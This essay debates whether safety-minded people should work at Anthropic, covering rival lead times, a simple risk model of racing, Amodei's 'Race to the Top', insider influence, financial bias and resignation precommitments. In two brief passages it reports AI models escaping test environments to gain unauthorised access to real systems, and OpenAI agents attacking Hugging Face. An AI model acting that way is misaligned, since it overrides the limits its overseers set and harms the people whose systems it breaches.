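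How far behind the rival is matters as much as its character, because a company whose competitor is three years behind has time to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if Anthropic alone stopped, another American company would probably lead next. The danger of an authoritarian state developing the technology first is a reason for the United States as a whole not to stop, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic in particular to stay at the frontier. The case for Anthropic staying there depends on it being safer than OpenAI or Google.

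The evidence on which AI companies are safer is mixed. Carlsmith feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'. But according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Two announcements can't establish which company is safer, but they don't suggest a large difference.

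Even a safer company may make things worse by adding to the competition. Suppose that a rival would build superintelligence with a 60 percent risk and the careful company with a 50 percent risk, and that the careful company has a chance w of getting there first. Suppose also that its presence makes everyone hurry, adding x points to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is

60 − 10w + x.

With a one-in-three chance of winning, the careful company reduces the risk only if the extra haste it causes adds less than 3.3 points. If it also persuades its rivals to be more careful, it can cause more haste than that and still reduce the risk.

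### Whether Anthropic has changed its rivals

Amodei calls this kind of persuasion a "Race to the Top", and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It works largely through hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

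The clearest recent example is OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, which followed Anthropic's. Amodei adds that an agreement at the White House recommended similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his account, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own to accept more scrutiny, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

OpenAI's leaders also seem to have already shared some of Anthropic's concerns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sloan posted this six days before Amodei published his own call for a slower pace. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI over the previous years, or OpenAI's researchers may have reached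 the same view by watching their own models. If they reached it on their own, Anthropic was partly replaceable as a reformer too.

In *Dario's weird race to the top*, the computer scientist Bau (2026) credits Anthropic with holding back a powerful model in April, when it could have made a lot of money and was competing fiercely with OpenAI. Bau thought the strategy was working "at least so far", but expected investors and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice for a company whose lead is at most a few months. But it won't necessarily delay the frontier by six weeks, because much of the recent improvement in Claude came from later stages of training.

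Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, gives the company a great deal of credit for such decisions but doubts that it has done good overall. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. It also argues that Anthropic helped Chinese companies, which could train their models on Claude's answers. If that is right, Anthropic's success has strengthened some of the rivals it wants to stay ahead of.

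According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader charge that the company's early researchers significantly sped up AI from the start while giving flawed safety reasons. Carlsmith agrees that they played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, citing Amodei's work on early GPT models. But he also notes that Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine.

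Most of this evidence comes from people who have worked at Anthropic or criticise it, and nobody has measured how much the company sped up AI development or made its rivals safer. The case that it sped up development seems somewhat stronger to me, because its models have at times been the most capable available, while its rivals had several other reasons to adopt its safety practices.

### Influence from the inside

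A safety-minded employee can improve a company only by changing what it does, and people who have thought about this disagree over how often that happens. One anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours saw significant benefits in having people who worry about AI in prominent positions throughout the industry. Another would favour taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior. For junior staff, that expert thought learning skills was the better reason to join, provided they guarded against a gradual change in their values.

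One of the experts most opposed to hastening AI said that joining weakens the message conscientious people would send by refusing. This expert also doubted that access to more advanced models makes up for lost time, and gave the example of a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI and 10 years with it. If humanity would survive only five years after such AI arrived, researchers could solve half the problem in that time, but they would need to have spent ten years beforehand solving the other half.

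Ben and Lawrence ended up agreeing more than their assigned positions suggest. Ben defended joining for people who have a concrete plan to prevent a catastrophe, who can limit the damage or expose wrongdoing from inside, or who are senior enough to warn the public and be believed. He also defended, more reluctantly, people who only keep some power out of worse hands. Both agreed that such cases are rare, perhaps fewer than ten among the thousands who have joined citing safety. That number is a guess, but if it's roughly right, a typical applicant shouldn't expect to be one of them.

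Ben also warned that if too many people reason this way, an organisation could end up relying on staff who oppose what it does, each of them there to moderate the others. He suggested that such people should supply no more than 5 percent of its resources. But he doubted that most of them had a better way to reduce the danger, because independent safety organisations couldn't employ them all. Many would take a job at another technology company instead.

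One reader replied that Ben and Lawrence had neglected the risk from a less careful rival. If safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful company, a worse one may take the lead, just as Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would. The comparison supports deciding to join based on the evidence available at the time. It also shows why anyone who joins has to keep checking whether the rival is still a threat, as Rotblat did.

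### Pay, status and judgement

People have a lot to gain from concluding that they are the careful ones. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's reasoning gives it an incentive to believe the worst of its competitors, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify racing them. Employees who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh did not realize how strong this bias was until after leaving.

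Money adds to the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and to stay in contact with people who hold different views.

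Outsiders have biases too. Someone who has given up a large salary has a reason to believe that leaving was right, and a critic whose reputation rests on warnings may find it hard to withdraw them. Zarkesh's views hardened during three months of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and those people have loyalties too. Carlsmith notes that people outside the companies may also own shares whose value depends on AI. But few outsiders have as much money at stake as an early employee of a frontier company, so the biases on each side don't cancel out.

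Statements people make against their own interest are therefore more informative. Carlsmith wrote that his new employer might help cause human extinction, and Zarkesh praised the company's sacrifices while arguing that it had done harm.

Joiners can also decide in advance what would make them leave. Ben proposed that they publish a list of red lines and meet every three months with three trusted outsiders, resigning if two of the three told them to. He thought nobody could work ethically at a company that refused to hire anyone on those terms. Lawrence doubted that people would agree to this in practice, or that a company would hire them if they did. He had already argued that very few people commit to leaving under stated conditions, and that those who do often don't follow through. He also said that the people who get these jobs tend to be more agreeable than average, and that people greatly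 underestimate the effects of peer pressure and money.

A company can bind itself in the same way. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But according to Zarkesh, Anthropic has removed its earlier commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities work under certain conditions.
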